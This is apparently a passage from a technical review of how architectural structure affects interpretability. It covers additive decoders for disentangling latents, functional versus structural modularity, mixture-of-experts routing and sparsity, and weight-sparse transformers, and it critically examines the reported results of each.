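The four quantities that involve p and q are the same for all pixels, while f′, f″, g′ and g″ differ from pixel to pixel. If the pixels respond in at least four sufficiently different ways, all four quantities must be zero. In particular, pₐp_b = 0, so near any given image, the height of the first ball depends on only one of a and b. The same holds for the second ball. Because the latents determine both heights and the heights determine both latents, each ball has its own latent.

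The proof needs several assumptions:

- The real images come from a smooth additive process, and different latents always give different images.
- The network has the correct number of latents, divided into blocks of the correct sizes.
- It reconstructs the training images perfectly.
- The pixels respond to the latents in enough different, curved ways. Two balls that each move in two dimensions need at least ten pixel values, which any ordinary image exceeds.

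So far, this guarantees separation only near each image, and a latent could still switch from one ball to the other between distant parts of the dataset. To rule that out, Lachapelle and colleagues also assume that the training data form one connected region and that different values of a block's latents never give the same partial image. The result is then unique apart from the order of the blocks, a relabelling within each block, and constants that can move between partial images, like the 10 that could move between f and g in the house-price model.

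The factors do not have to be independent, which is an advantage over penalties that reward independence, because factors in real images often occur together. However, the designer has to know the blocks, and Lachapelle and colleagues leave learning them from data to future work. Smaller blocks give a stronger guarantee but allow fewer kinds of image.

The researchers trained additive and ordinary decoders ten times each on small images of two balls, without a regularisation penalty. They then measured how well each block of learned latents predicted one ball's position, with 100 as a perfect score.

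| Training images | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Balls move vertically, never both in the upper half | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Balls move in two dimensions, independently | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Balls move in two dimensions, with dependence | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both kinds of decoder reconstructed the images almost perfectly, so comparing their reconstruction errors would not have shown the difference. In the first two rows, the additive decoder's scores varied between runs, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points. The theorem describes perfect solutions and doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

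An additive decoder can also generate combinations of latent values that were absent from its training images. In the first experiment, no training image had both balls in the upper half, but the network had learned what each ball looks like there and could add the two partial images. On such images, the additive decoder's latents scored 89.5 and the ordinary decoder's 73.7. This works only for new combinations of values that appeared in training. When Leeb and colleagues left one shape, the ball, out of the training images, their networks reconstructed it as a shape that had been included, such as a cylinder.

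### The same restriction as a penalty

A designer can also push a decoder towards additivity by penalising its mixed second derivatives, much as Di Cecco's penalty does for house prices. Peebles and colleagues had earlier proposed this for decoders with one latent per block, and found that it could disentangle latents on rendered scenes. Lachapelle and colleagues use their theorem to explain this result, but they did not train a penalised decoder to compare with their own, so it isn't known which recovers the factors more reliably.

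Related penalties gave mixed results when Burns and colleagues used contrastive learning, which has no decoder and trains a network to give similar representations to related images. Their images showed a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, and they wanted half the representation to encode the digit and the other half the background. A penalty on information shared between the halves produced no separation. A penalty that made the halves perpendicular gave the desired pattern in one of five runs, and a penalty on interactions between the halves did so in four of five.

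Even then, the separation was partial. In one run with the interaction penalty, a classifier identified the digit from one half with 74.7 per cent accuracy and from the other with 57.5 per cent. In a network trained with labels, the figures were 97.3 and 11.7 per cent. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the penalty acts on the training loss, not on how a decoder builds an image.

### Objects that hide each other

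An additive decoder cannot represent one object hiding part of another, which is very common in pictures. If a white ball of brightness 1 passes in front of a grey ball of brightness 0.5, the pixels where they overlap should have brightness 1, but an additive decoder that draws each ball correctly on its own gives them 1.5. Whether the grey ball is visible at a pixel depends on where the white ball is, and an additive decoder leaves out such interactions. Lachapelle and colleagues removed all images with overlapping balls from their two-dimensional experiments.

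Object-centric models such as MONet use masks to handle overlapping objects. Each slot gives every pixel a score, and the model compares the scores across slots to determine which object to show. Each mask therefore depends on all the slots, so these decoders are not additive and the theorem does not apply to them. Lachapelle and colleagues suggest that their similarity to additive decoders may still help to explain why such models separate objects. Brady and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for decoders in which each pixel depends on only one object at a time, but smooth decoders of this kind are a special case of additive decoders, so they cannot represent overlap either.

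## Networks divided into modules

Dividing an image model's latents into slots did not reliably keep information about one object out of another object's slot. Dividing the network itself into subnetworks, or modules, presents a similar problem, because one module can take part in several functions and several modules can share a single function.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes *structural modularity* from *functional modularity*. Structural modularity is the degree to which neurons connect more densely within their own group than to other groups. Functional modularity is the degree to which the groups perform separate, specialised functions. A designer can set structural modularity directly, but a person trying to understand the network needs functional modularity.

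A common measure of structural modularity, Q, is the share of a network's connections that lie within modules, minus the share that random wiring would put there. Suppose a network has two modules of equal size. Each has all its possible internal connections, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between the two exist. The share inside modules is then 1/(1 + p), and random wiring would give one half, so

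Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2.

This is zero when every neuron connects to every other, and 0.5 when the modules are completely separate.

### Two modules that need to exchange one bit

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how large Q must be for two modules to specialise. Each module had 100 neurons and received its own handwritten digit for five time steps. The task was to output one digit if both were even or both odd, and the other digit otherwise. Each module can therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether it is odd or even. They varied the number of connections between the modules from one in each direction to all 10,000.

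They measured specialisation in three ways.

- *Bottleneck*: They placed five extra neurons between each module and its output. After training on the main task, they froze everything before the final connections and retrained those to recognise one of the two digits. The five neurons were necessary because an output retrained on all 100 could recognise digits very well even when the module's recurrent weights were random.
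- *Weight mask*: They searched for the 5 per cent of the trained weights that recognised a given digit best with the others switched off, and counted how many of these lay in each module.
- *Correlation*: They compared a module's activity on pairs of inputs that shared one digit. A specialised module's activity should change little when only the other module's digit changes.

Each measure gives a module one value for its own digit and one for the other digit. The specialisation score is the difference between the two values divided by their sum.

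A perfectly modular solution could score below 1 on the bottleneck measure. Each module has to combine its own digit with the other digit's parity. Given the pairs that Béna and Goodman excluded from the task, knowing both leaves four possibilities for the other digit, so a retrained output could guess it correctly a quarter of the time. A module that always recognised its own digit would then score (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6. The score is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for judging how completely one network has separated the digits.

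Over ten training runs at each setting, all three scores rose as the number of connections between the modules fell. The bottleneck and correlation scores began to rise only when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections remained (100 in each direction, Q = 0.49). The weight-mask score began to rise earlier, but rose substantially only once about 11 per cent remained (Q = 0.4). At Q = 0.35, which Béna and Goodman count as a high degree of structural modularity, the modules could still have almost no functional specialisation.

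The modules needed to exchange only one bit, which a single connection could carry. With a hundred connections they could share much more, and nothing in the task discouraged them from doing so. Béna and Goodman suggest that the threshold may be so extreme because the task requires so little communication. To choose the right limit, a designer would need to know how much the modules have to exchange, as with the width of the messages in the force-law networks.

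### Effects of the task and the available resources

In their 2025 study, Béna and Goodman used modules of only 25 neurons and corrected the scores for chance. They kept the correlation measure and replaced the other two. For one new measure, they trained a separate network to read each digit from a module's activity. For the other, they deleted a module and checked which digit became harder to recognise. Specialisation was still weak at Q values just above 0.4, where fewer than 70 of the 625 possible connections in each direction remained. Accuracy on the main task improved with more connections, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing one of the least specialised.

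Specialisation also depended on the data. When the two digits were often the same, the modules specialised less, because recognising one digit already revealed much about the other. When each module received letters from a different part of the alphabet, the modules specialised more, because skill at recognising one set was less useful for the other.

Limiting the network's resources also encouraged specialisation, but which limit mattered most depended on the architecture. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between modules had the largest effect. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was much weaker and depended mainly on the number of neurons. It appeared when the modules became too small for either to recognise both digits alone.

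How much the modules specialised also depended on how the network chose its final answer. When each module proposed an answer and the network used the one with the highest score, a single module often made most of the decisions, so it had to recognise both digits. The modules specialised more when both fed into a shared output. Béna and Goodman point out that having one module decide and the other supply information is also a division of labour, although their measures don't detect it.

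They also found that specialisation changed while the network processed a single input. It dropped as soon as densely connected modules began to communicate, and with noisy images it continued to fall at later time steps. In another experiment, where the digits appeared at different times, a module began to specialise in the other digit before its own appeared. A label such as "the module for the left digit" may therefore be accurate at only some time steps.

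These are small networks on artificial tasks, but the tasks were designed to be easy to divide. Béna and Goodman conclude that structural modularity may not be enough to produce functional specialisation. They also mention two studies in which networks became modular under a penalty on connections, but both needed an additional regularisation or optimisation technique.

### Learning which module to use

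Instead of limiting communication between modules, a designer can add a router that decides how much each module contributes to the output. Mixture-of-experts language models, which the next section covers, use this design. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested it on tasks with known rules. In the simplest task, the input consists of two numbers and a label for the rule, and each rule prescribes a different weighted sum,

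y = αx₁ + βx₂.

With as many modules as rules, the correct decomposition is one module per rule. Mittal and colleagues compared four kinds of network:

- a *monolithic* network, which is a single network that receives the numbers and the rule label
- a *modular* network, in which every module receives the same input and outputs both an answer and a confidence, and the final output averages the answers, weighted by confidence
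- a modular network whose router receives only the rule label, so the numbers cannot distract it
- a *ground-truth* network, whose router is fixed in advance to send each rule to its own module.

With enough capacity, the other networks can represent any solution that the ground-truth network can. If they then fail to specialise, the cause is their training rather than a limit on what their architecture can express.

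Routing can go wrong in two ways. *Collapse* means some modules go unused while others handle several rules. For R equally common rules, one measure of collapse is 1 − R × (the share of the least-used module). *Poor specialisation* means the choice of module depends too little on the rule. Mittal and colleagues measure this with 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between rule and module, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. Lower values are better on both measures. The table gives both values for three ways of routing four equally common rules.

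| Routing | Collapse | Poor specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| Two rules share a module and one module is unused | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |

One further measure compares the routing with the nearest perfect one-to-one assignment of modules to rules. Another tests whether the modules' shares of the work track changes in how common each rule is.

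Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, with between 2 and 32 rules and with feedforward, recurrent and attention-based modules. The ground-truth network performed best in most comparisons. The modular network usually beat the monolithic one, but often by a small margin, and the monolithic network was sometimes better when there were few rules. Trained routers specialised more than random routing did, but far less than the ground-truth network, and both collapse and specialisation became worse as the number of rules increased. Giving the router only the rule label helped slightly. Mittal and colleagues did not tune their generic training settings, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

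They conclude that modular networks need some additional bias and suggest regularisation as one option, such as a load-balancing penalty that encourages equal use of the modules. They did not test this. Equal use rules out collapse but does not guarantee specialisation, since the routing in the last row of the table uses every module equally and has no specialisation.

### When modules learn the right parts

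Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) studied mathematically what information must be withheld from a module in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*. Their networks are linear, and each input describes an object both by features it shares with other objects, such as size, shape and colour, and by a unique identity code. Three features with two values each give eight objects. To predict a shared feature, a network can use either the features or the identity codes. If it uses only the features, training on three suitable objects is enough for it to predict correctly for all eight. Three objects chosen at random are suitable 57 per cent of the time, and four are suitable 91 per cent of the time. A network that relies on identity codes must be trained on all eight.

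Jarvis and colleagues proved that gradient descent from small random weights always leads an undivided network to use both shared features and identity codes. Splitting the network by output did not prevent this if the module that predicted shared features still received identity codes. Only a complete split, with shared features going to one module and identity codes to another, produced a module that relied on shared features alone.

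The theorem counts any use of the identity codes as failure, however small. When a network is trained on all eight objects to predict their shape, coded as 1 or −1, gradient descent from near zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest total squared weights. If each identity code is a single 1 among zeros, this fit takes eight-ninths of the prediction from the shape input and one-ninth from the code. The code's share rises to three-elevenths with three copies of the code, and falls below 0.1 per cent with ten features, 1,024 objects and one copy. An undivided network can therefore come close to the right solution when many examples share each feature and identifying details are weak.

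For a more realistic test, Jarvis and colleagues used images of three handwritten digits side by side. The networks had to predict each digit separately and classify the whole number as one of 1,000 categories. A network with separate layers for the two outputs predicted the individual digits almost perfectly on new images. When the outputs shared layers, learning the whole-number categories interfered with recognising the digits. The researchers had chosen in advance which layers served which output, so the network did not have to discover the division. Jarvis and colleagues say that how to find the correct division is an open question, and cite earlier work in which neural module networks developed specialised modules only with strong regularisation.

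Another experiment also gave the modules their inputs in advance. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, whose main result concerns noise, also describes networks trained on functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)].

In the divided network, each input enters its own block, and a later layer combines the blocks' outputs. For a bell-shaped function such as exp(−x₁² − x₂²), each block should compute a quadratic curve, and the plotted outputs were quadratic. However, all the networks were trained with weight decay, so the experiment doesn't show whether the division would have been enough without it.

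Starting weights can also determine whether modules specialise in separate parts of a task. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), each module received a learned projection of the input, and the network added up the modules' outputs. On a task based on sine waves, an ordinary modular network did worse than a monolithic one, but a modular network did better when its modules' starting weights were chosen by a special method. On composite images, the method made each module respond to a single component image before any training on the task.

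### When the data identify the modules

In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) asked when a network can recover modules from examples of what they do in combination. They used a *hypernetwork*, which produces the weights of a second network. It stores several weight matrices, or modules, and each task uses a weighted sum of a few of them. Schug and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, training can identify the modules up to a linear transformation without examples of every combination.

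As with the force-law messages, each stored module can therefore be a mixture of the true modules, even if the network performs new combinations correctly.

The training tasks also have to connect the modules. Suppose that some tasks combine A with B and others combine C with D, but none combines modules from different pairs. A network could learn the two pairs in separate sets of hidden units, and it would then fail on a task that combines A with C. For example, if a hidden unit should receive 3 from A and −2 from C, its correct output is max(0, 3 − 2) = 1, but two separate units would give max(0, 3) + max(0, −2) = 3. Training on tasks that combine B with C as well would connect the pairs.

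Schug and colleagues reported that modular networks generalised to new combinations in their experiments, while monolithic ones did not. Two of them, Akram and Schug, later worked on a study that had a different result for larger networks.

### Compositional generalisation in ordinary networks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained ordinary feedforward networks on the same kind of task. They included a description of the task in the input and kept some combinations of modules out of the training data. As they increased the number of training tasks and the size of the network, performance on the new combinations rose to nearly perfect. This is perhaps surprising, because a larger network can also memorise more tasks. They also proved that a standard network can represent the general solution with a number of neurons proportional to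 the number of modules. The number of possible combinations grows much faster, so for large task families the general solution is far simpler than memorising every task.

They also tested whether the network's hidden activity revealed which modules a task used and how strongly. Each task used up to three of 16 modules, and a linear formula could not fully recover the modules from any of the three task descriptions. All values in the table are R², where 1 is perfect.

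| Task description | Modules readable from the description | Modules readable from hidden activity | Performance on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled by a random network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Scrambled by shuffling intervals | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| A few solved examples | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last row, the network had to learn the modules from examples, and no part of its architecture was reserved for them. Weighted sums of its hidden activity recovered the modules well, but finding the right sums required the true module strengths as training data. The method therefore could not have been used to discover modules that were not already known.

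Success also depended on which combinations the training data covered. A module that never appeared in training could not be learned, and the combinations again had to connect the modules. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports a similar condition for image models. In its experiments, more data helped only if the data were more diverse, and covering more combinations led the models to represent concepts as additive components.

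Redhardt and colleagues weaken the case that a network needs built-in modules to handle new combinations, but they don't show that an ordinary network contains modules a person could pull out and reuse. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looked for such modules by finding which weights perform a given function, and concluded that the modules of typical networks do not tend to encourage compositional solutions.

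### Modules hidden across neurons

All the measures in Béna and Goodman's studies start from two groups of neurons that the designer has chosen. But a network might separate two functions along directions that run across all its neurons. If one neuron's activity is a + b and another's is a − b, each neuron's activity depends on both a and b, but the sum of the two activities depends only on a and their difference only on b.

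Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such directions in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For two tasks with no computation in common, they looked for a *double dissociation*, in which deleting one part of the activity would impair only the first task and deleting another part would impair only the second. The networks' hidden units used either softplus (a smooth version of max(0, z)) or tanh (which levels off in both directions). The table gives the strength of the dissociation, where a higher score means more selective damage.

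| Parts searched for | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons, chosen by their activity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, a more thorough search over neurons raised the score only to 0.08. This network has almost no modules when judged by its neurons, but it separates the tasks fairly well along other directions. The softplus network shows that an architectural choice unrelated to modules can affect whether functions line up with neurons. The softplus network's score fell slightly with the more general map. Such maps include every rotation, so the search did not always find the best directions.

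These results count against the assumption that functional modularity requires structural modularity. They also show that a structural division could still help, because a person knows which neurons to examine when a network's designed modules have specialised. In the tanh network, someone first has to name two functions, collect examples of each and train a search for the directions that separate them.

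Saha and colleagues also found separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. They tested these subspaces by checking whether an example's nearest neighbours within each one shared the expected property, such as a picture's style, rather than by deleting parts of the activity to see which abilities suffered. This shows that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the model processes them separately.

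## Language models with built-in structure

Saha and colleagues separated syntax from meaning in language models that had no parts designed for either. Even an ordinary language model has some structure that makes it easier to interpret. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, which is a word or a piece of one, and every layer adds its result to that list. A final matrix turns the list h into a score for each possible next token. The score for one token is w·h, where w is that token's row of the matrix, so any part of h perpendicular to w has no effect on that score.

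Saurez, Lee and Har argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) that this forces transformers to represent properties as fixed directions, which researchers can find with weighted sums. They trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear network in place of the final matrix. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a weighted sum of its internal values gave the right answer only about 20 per cent of the time, and those values did not form the circle of the Fourier algorithm. The circle did form in some other runs. A linear final step may therefore encourage readable directions, but it does not limit how many there are or give each a clear meaning. Designers have tried to add more structure, mostly in the feedforward layers, where superposition makes hidden units hard to read.

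### Softmax linear units

An early attempt changed only the function that the hidden units apply. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced softmax linear units, or SoLU, in 2022. These multiply each hidden unit's value by its softmax weight, which is large only if the value stands out from the others in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

If four hidden units each have the value 2, each gets a weight of ¼ and outputs 0.5. If one has the value 8 and the other three are 0, it outputs almost 8. The layer therefore discourages spreading a feature over many hidden units by shrinking the output when this happens, but it doesn't prevent it, and training includes no penalty for it.

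People inspected the text that most strongly activated each hidden unit, without knowing which kind of network the unit came from. They quickly found a plausible meaning for about 60 per cent of the hidden units in the modified networks, compared with about 35 per cent in ordinary ones. However, the modified networks performed worse until the researchers added a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard size and can enlarge a pattern of small values again. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some features were passing through the layer as small values, which would mean that the visible units had become easier to interpret partly because other features had become harder to find.

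A later test was less favourable to SoLU. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained small language models on written chess moves, which determine the position on the board. For each property of the position, they found the hidden unit that best predicted it and recorded that unit's F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The average of these scores, called coverage, was 0.306 with SoLU and 0.356 with ordinary hidden units. SoLU also had a slightly higher prediction error.

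### How experts share the work

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feedforward layer with several smaller networks, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A router scores every expert, keeps the K highest scores and converts them into weights ω that add up to 1. The output is

ω₁E₁(x) + ω₂E₂(x) + …,

where Eⱼ(x) is the output of expert j, and ωⱼ is zero for every expert that the router did not choose. Developers use this design because it adds weights to the model without adding much computation per token.

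The architecture fixes the number of experts and how many run at once, but not what each one does. Routing can collapse, because experts that receive more tokens improve faster and then attract even more. Developers usually add a load-balancing loss to prevent this. A common version is a small constant times

N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_NP_N),

where N is the number of experts, fⱼ is the share of tokens that expert j receives, and Pⱼ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. With four experts and even routing, the expression equals 1. If every token goes to one expert with certainty, it equals 4. This loss is a form of regularisation, so a readable mixture-of-experts model is not evidence that structure worked alone.

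### Does routing reduce superposition?

If an expert receives only some kinds of input, it has fewer features to store and less need to mix them. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested this in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, using toy networks that compress a list of features and then rebuild it. With 20 features and six internal dimensions, a dense network (one without experts) represented ten features, and a network with three two-dimensional experts represented eight. Only one expert ran at a time, so features in different experts could not interfere with each other, whereas any two features in the dense network could.

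In a larger comparison, Chaudhari and colleagues used 100 features and divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The number of features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose. Part of this trend may come from the measure itself, which weights each expert by a quantity pⱼ and divides the total by the number of active experts. They describe pⱼ both as the probability that the expert is active and as its average weight in the output, but these are equal only when one expert runs at a time. If they used the average weight, the result is half what it should be for the network with 10 experts, which runs two at once, and a fifth of what it should be for the network with 20, which runs five.

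The dense network also rebuilt the features more accurately at every level of feature sparsity. Superposition let it store more features. The gap in accuracy narrowed with more experts, but it still contradicts the abstract's suggestion that interpretability need not reduce performance. It is also unclear whether the experts needed regularisation, because Chaudhari and colleagues write both that they used a load-balancing loss in this experiment and that they omitted it.

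The router's starting weights affected what the experts learned. In 100 networks with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature without interference. When the researchers set the starting weights so that each expert received its own group of features, the number fell to 335.

In theory, enough experts could remove superposition entirely. If no input contains more features than an expert has dimensions, the model can have one expert for every possible combination of features. This takes 190 experts for 20 features and two dimensions per expert, but about 17 trillion for 100 features and ten dimensions per expert.

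Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 existing language models. They tested how well a classifier could detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code, from 1 to 64 hidden units. A single hidden unit was often nearly enough in mixture-of-experts models, while dense models usually needed several. The difference was largest in models that run a small share of their experts. OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, also did better than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

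However, the comparison is biased towards the mixtures. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues took the best result from any layer and any expert, and tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. As they acknowledge, the router had therefore already done some of the sorting, whereas the hidden units in a dense model were tested on all the tokens. Filtering can also unbalance the sample. If 90% of an expert's tokens have the property, a classifier that always predicts "yes" has an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. The results show that the router and a hidden unit together can identify a concept, but not that the hidden unit responds less to other concepts than one in a dense model does.

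Herbst and colleagues then treated each expert as a single unit. A language model was given the 20 passages in which an expert contributed most to the output and generated a one-sentence description of the expert's role. A second model used the description to distinguish new passages that activated the expert from passages that activated other experts. For most descriptions, its F1 score was above 0.8. The roles described tended to be narrow, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, or completing the names of Iranian administrative districts.

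Plausible descriptions can be misleading, as Heap and colleagues found with random networks, so the researchers also used the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE to make predictions. If an expert was described as completing idioms, they would write "the elephant in the room" and check whether it raised the score of "room". In most cases the expert was either the largest contributor in its layer or among the top eight. OLMoE runs eight experts per layer, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. That is still informative, because the router did not choose it for 80 per cent of prompts written for other experts. The researchers measured each expert's direct contribution to the score but did not delete the expert to see what changed.

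### Making experts sparser

Yang and colleagues designed a mixture of experts, MoE-X, specifically for interpretability. They observe that a mixture is equivalent to one very wide feedforward layer containing the hidden units of all the experts, most of which are zero because their experts were not chosen. The hidden units inside a chosen expert can still all be active, so Yang and colleagues made two changes.

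Yang and colleagues used max(0, z) for the hidden units instead of the smoother GELU. Of 4,096 hidden units, this reduced the average number active from about 4,091 to 166. They also replaced the router with one that selects the experts likely to have the fewest active hidden units. If an expert's weights roughly follow normal distributions, one can calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its hidden units' inputs without running it. The expected share of active hidden units is then Φ(μ/σ), the probability that a standard normal variable is below μ/σ. Because this formula contains the expert's own weights, training that makes the router more likely to select an expert also makes that expert sparser. They call this implicit regularisation, and they also kept an ordinary load-balancing loss.

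The table shows results on chess. Coverage is the measure described earlier, and reconstruction measures how much of the board one can recover from the hidden units.

| Network | Prediction error | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, max(0, z) | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Mixture of experts, GELU | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Mixture of experts, max(0, z) | not given | 0.418 | 0.829 |
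| MoE-X: max(0, z) and the new router | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of MoE-X's advantage in reconstruction over an ordinary mixture comes from max(0, z), and the new router adds only about 0.01 to either score. In the dense network, max(0, z) lowered both scores, so greater sparsity alone cannot explain the advantage. The mixtures also had 16,384 hidden units in total, compared with 4,096 in the dense networks. Since coverage uses the best hidden unit for each property, having four times as many units can raise it even if the typical unit is no easier to interpret.

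In preliminary experiments, the researchers also tried an L1 penalty on the hidden units, but dropped it because it was hard to tune and did little to reduce the number of active units. This is a rare case of the same team trying both a penalty and a structural change for the same purpose in a language model, but they report no figures for the penalty.

MoE-X predicted ordinary text about as well as another mixture-of-experts model. On web text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity (lower is better) of 19.4, against 18.4 for an ordinary mixture. In a larger pair, MoE-X did better, with 14.8 against 15.4. Dense models had higher perplexities, 22.8 and 17.2, but used fewer parameters per token. Automatically generated descriptions predicted the activity of MoE-X's hidden units about as well as that of sparse-autoencoder features from a small dense model, and better in the larger version of MoE-X.

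### Giving each expert its own outputs

Even specialised experts add their results to the same list of numbers, so their contributions mix immediately. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving each expert its own positions in the layer's output. Each chosen expert receives the whole input but writes only to its own positions, and the positions of unchosen experts stay at zero.

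The first experiment used a task with known hidden causes. Each example has one of 32 causes, which determines the likely values of two strings of zeros and ones. The network is given one string and has to infer the cause to predict the other. Dense networks, ordinary mixtures and wide experts predicted equally well. The two kinds of router also carried about the same amount of information about the cause, roughly 3.0 out of a possible 3.5 units. But with wide experts, each output position depended more on a single cause, and deleting one expert's positions damaged predictions for fewer causes.

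This isolates the effect of separate outputs better than a comparison with a dense network would. However, the measures cover only fixed output positions, so an ordinary mixture would score poorly if it separated the causes along other directions, as Saha and colleagues' tanh network did with its tasks.

For the language models, Mankash and colleagues used 768 experts in each of 19 layers and ran 38 of them per token. Each expert has eight hidden units and writes a single number. After 25 trial runs, some incomplete, they settled on two auxiliary losses to keep the router stable, one that balances load and one that limits large router scores. The structure guarantees that experts do not overwrite each other within a layer, although later layers can mix the numbers again. Training still relies on penalties to keep the experts in use.

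To measure readability, a language model described what each output position responded to, then rated how well the description fitted new passages. If r is the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and q is the rating with a description borrowed from another position, the score is

specificity = (r − q)/(1 − q).

The correction makes a large difference. Descriptions for the ordinary mixture had a higher r than those for wide experts (0.630 against 0.601), but they were so general that borrowed descriptions scored 0.495, compared with 0.162 for wide experts. The table also gives the specificity after a random rotation of each layer's output, and for sparse autoencoders trained on the same output.

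| Model | Prediction error | Own positions | After rotation | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Ordinary mixture | 2.220 | 0.268 | 0.289 | not given |
| Wide experts | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 | 0.556 |

The positions a person would naturally inspect are no more readable than random directions in the dense model and the ordinary mixture, but are clearly more readable in the wide experts. This could be because each of their positions belongs to one expert or because each is zero for about 95 per cent of tokens, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. A sparse autoencoder brought the dense model close to the wide experts' score without changing the model's architecture.

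The wide experts predicted text slightly better than the dense model with nearly the same computation per token, although they store 2.6 times as many weights. In an earlier test with ten layers, the dense model did better. The ordinary mixture is the more relevant comparison. Its prediction error was 0.197 lower than that of the wide experts, which means their perplexity was about 22 per cent higher. Part of that gap may arise because the ordinary mixture stores a third more weights and does 3 per cent more computation.

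Mankash and colleagues also traced a prediction through four output positions. After "A right angle is 90", the model gives "degrees" a probability of 0.715. Setting the four positions to zero lowered the score for "degrees" by 1.79, far more than comparable random deletions, but its probability fell only to 0.670. If the scores of the other words had stayed the same, it would have fallen to about 0.3, so most of the change must have affected competing words too. The four positions matter to the prediction, but they seem less specific to "degrees" than the drop in its score suggests.

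### When the data determine the experts

Readable experts are more useful if another training run would find the same ones. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, analyse when data are enough to recover the experts without a penalty. They assume that the data come from a mixture with a known number of experts and that training finds the best fit. For each input, the router chooses K of the k experts, then picks one of these at random according to its weights, and that expert produces the output plus noise.

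If two active experts give similar outputs, errors in one can partly cancel errors in the other, and the data hardly reveal it. Let Δ be the smallest average difference between any two experts and n the number of examples. When all k experts are active, the researchers' bound on the error in each expert is proportional to

Δ^(−(2k − 2)) × √(log n/n).

When only K experts are active, K replaces k in the exponent. With eight experts, halving Δ multiplies the bound by 16,384 if all of them are active and by 4 if two are. Offsetting this increase would take roughly 270 million times as many examples in the first case and 16 times as many in the second. With one active expert, Δ has no effect on the bound.

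This supports the idea that structure by itself can improve identifiability, within limits. The sparse result describes each expert only on the inputs where it is active, and the matching between true and fitted experts can differ between regions of inputs. With one active expert, the theorem guarantees recovery of the function used for each input, but not of every expert as a whole. The formulas are also upper bounds on the errors, so the true errors might depend less on Δ.

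Language models differ from this setting because they add the outputs of the active experts. When two experts always run together with equal weights, part of one's output can shift to the other without changing the sum, as happens with correlated inputs in an additive model, and the theorem does not rule this out.

### Setting most weights to zero

Routing switches whole experts off, but the hidden units inside them remain densely connected. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed individual connections by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. At that level, a matrix that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs would keep about 1,000 of its million weights, or one per output on average.

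This method lies between a constraint and a penalty. The designer sets a strict limit on the number of non-zero weights in advance, which an L1 penalty does not provide. In an additive network the designer also decides which connections exist, but here training selects them, so they depend on the data, the starting weights and the optimiser. Training starts with a dense network and tightens the limit gradually, much as one might increase a penalty.

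To measure interpretability, the OpenAI researchers chose 20 simple tasks in Python code and searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do each one. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction error on ordinary text. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two hidden units in the first layer detect the presence of a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. An attention head near the end of the network then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position.

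Circuit size is a more objective measure than a person's judgement, but a small circuit can still contain parts with no clear meaning. A model may also use additional circuits for harder examples. The tasks were also simple enough that a person could guess a reasonable algorithm.

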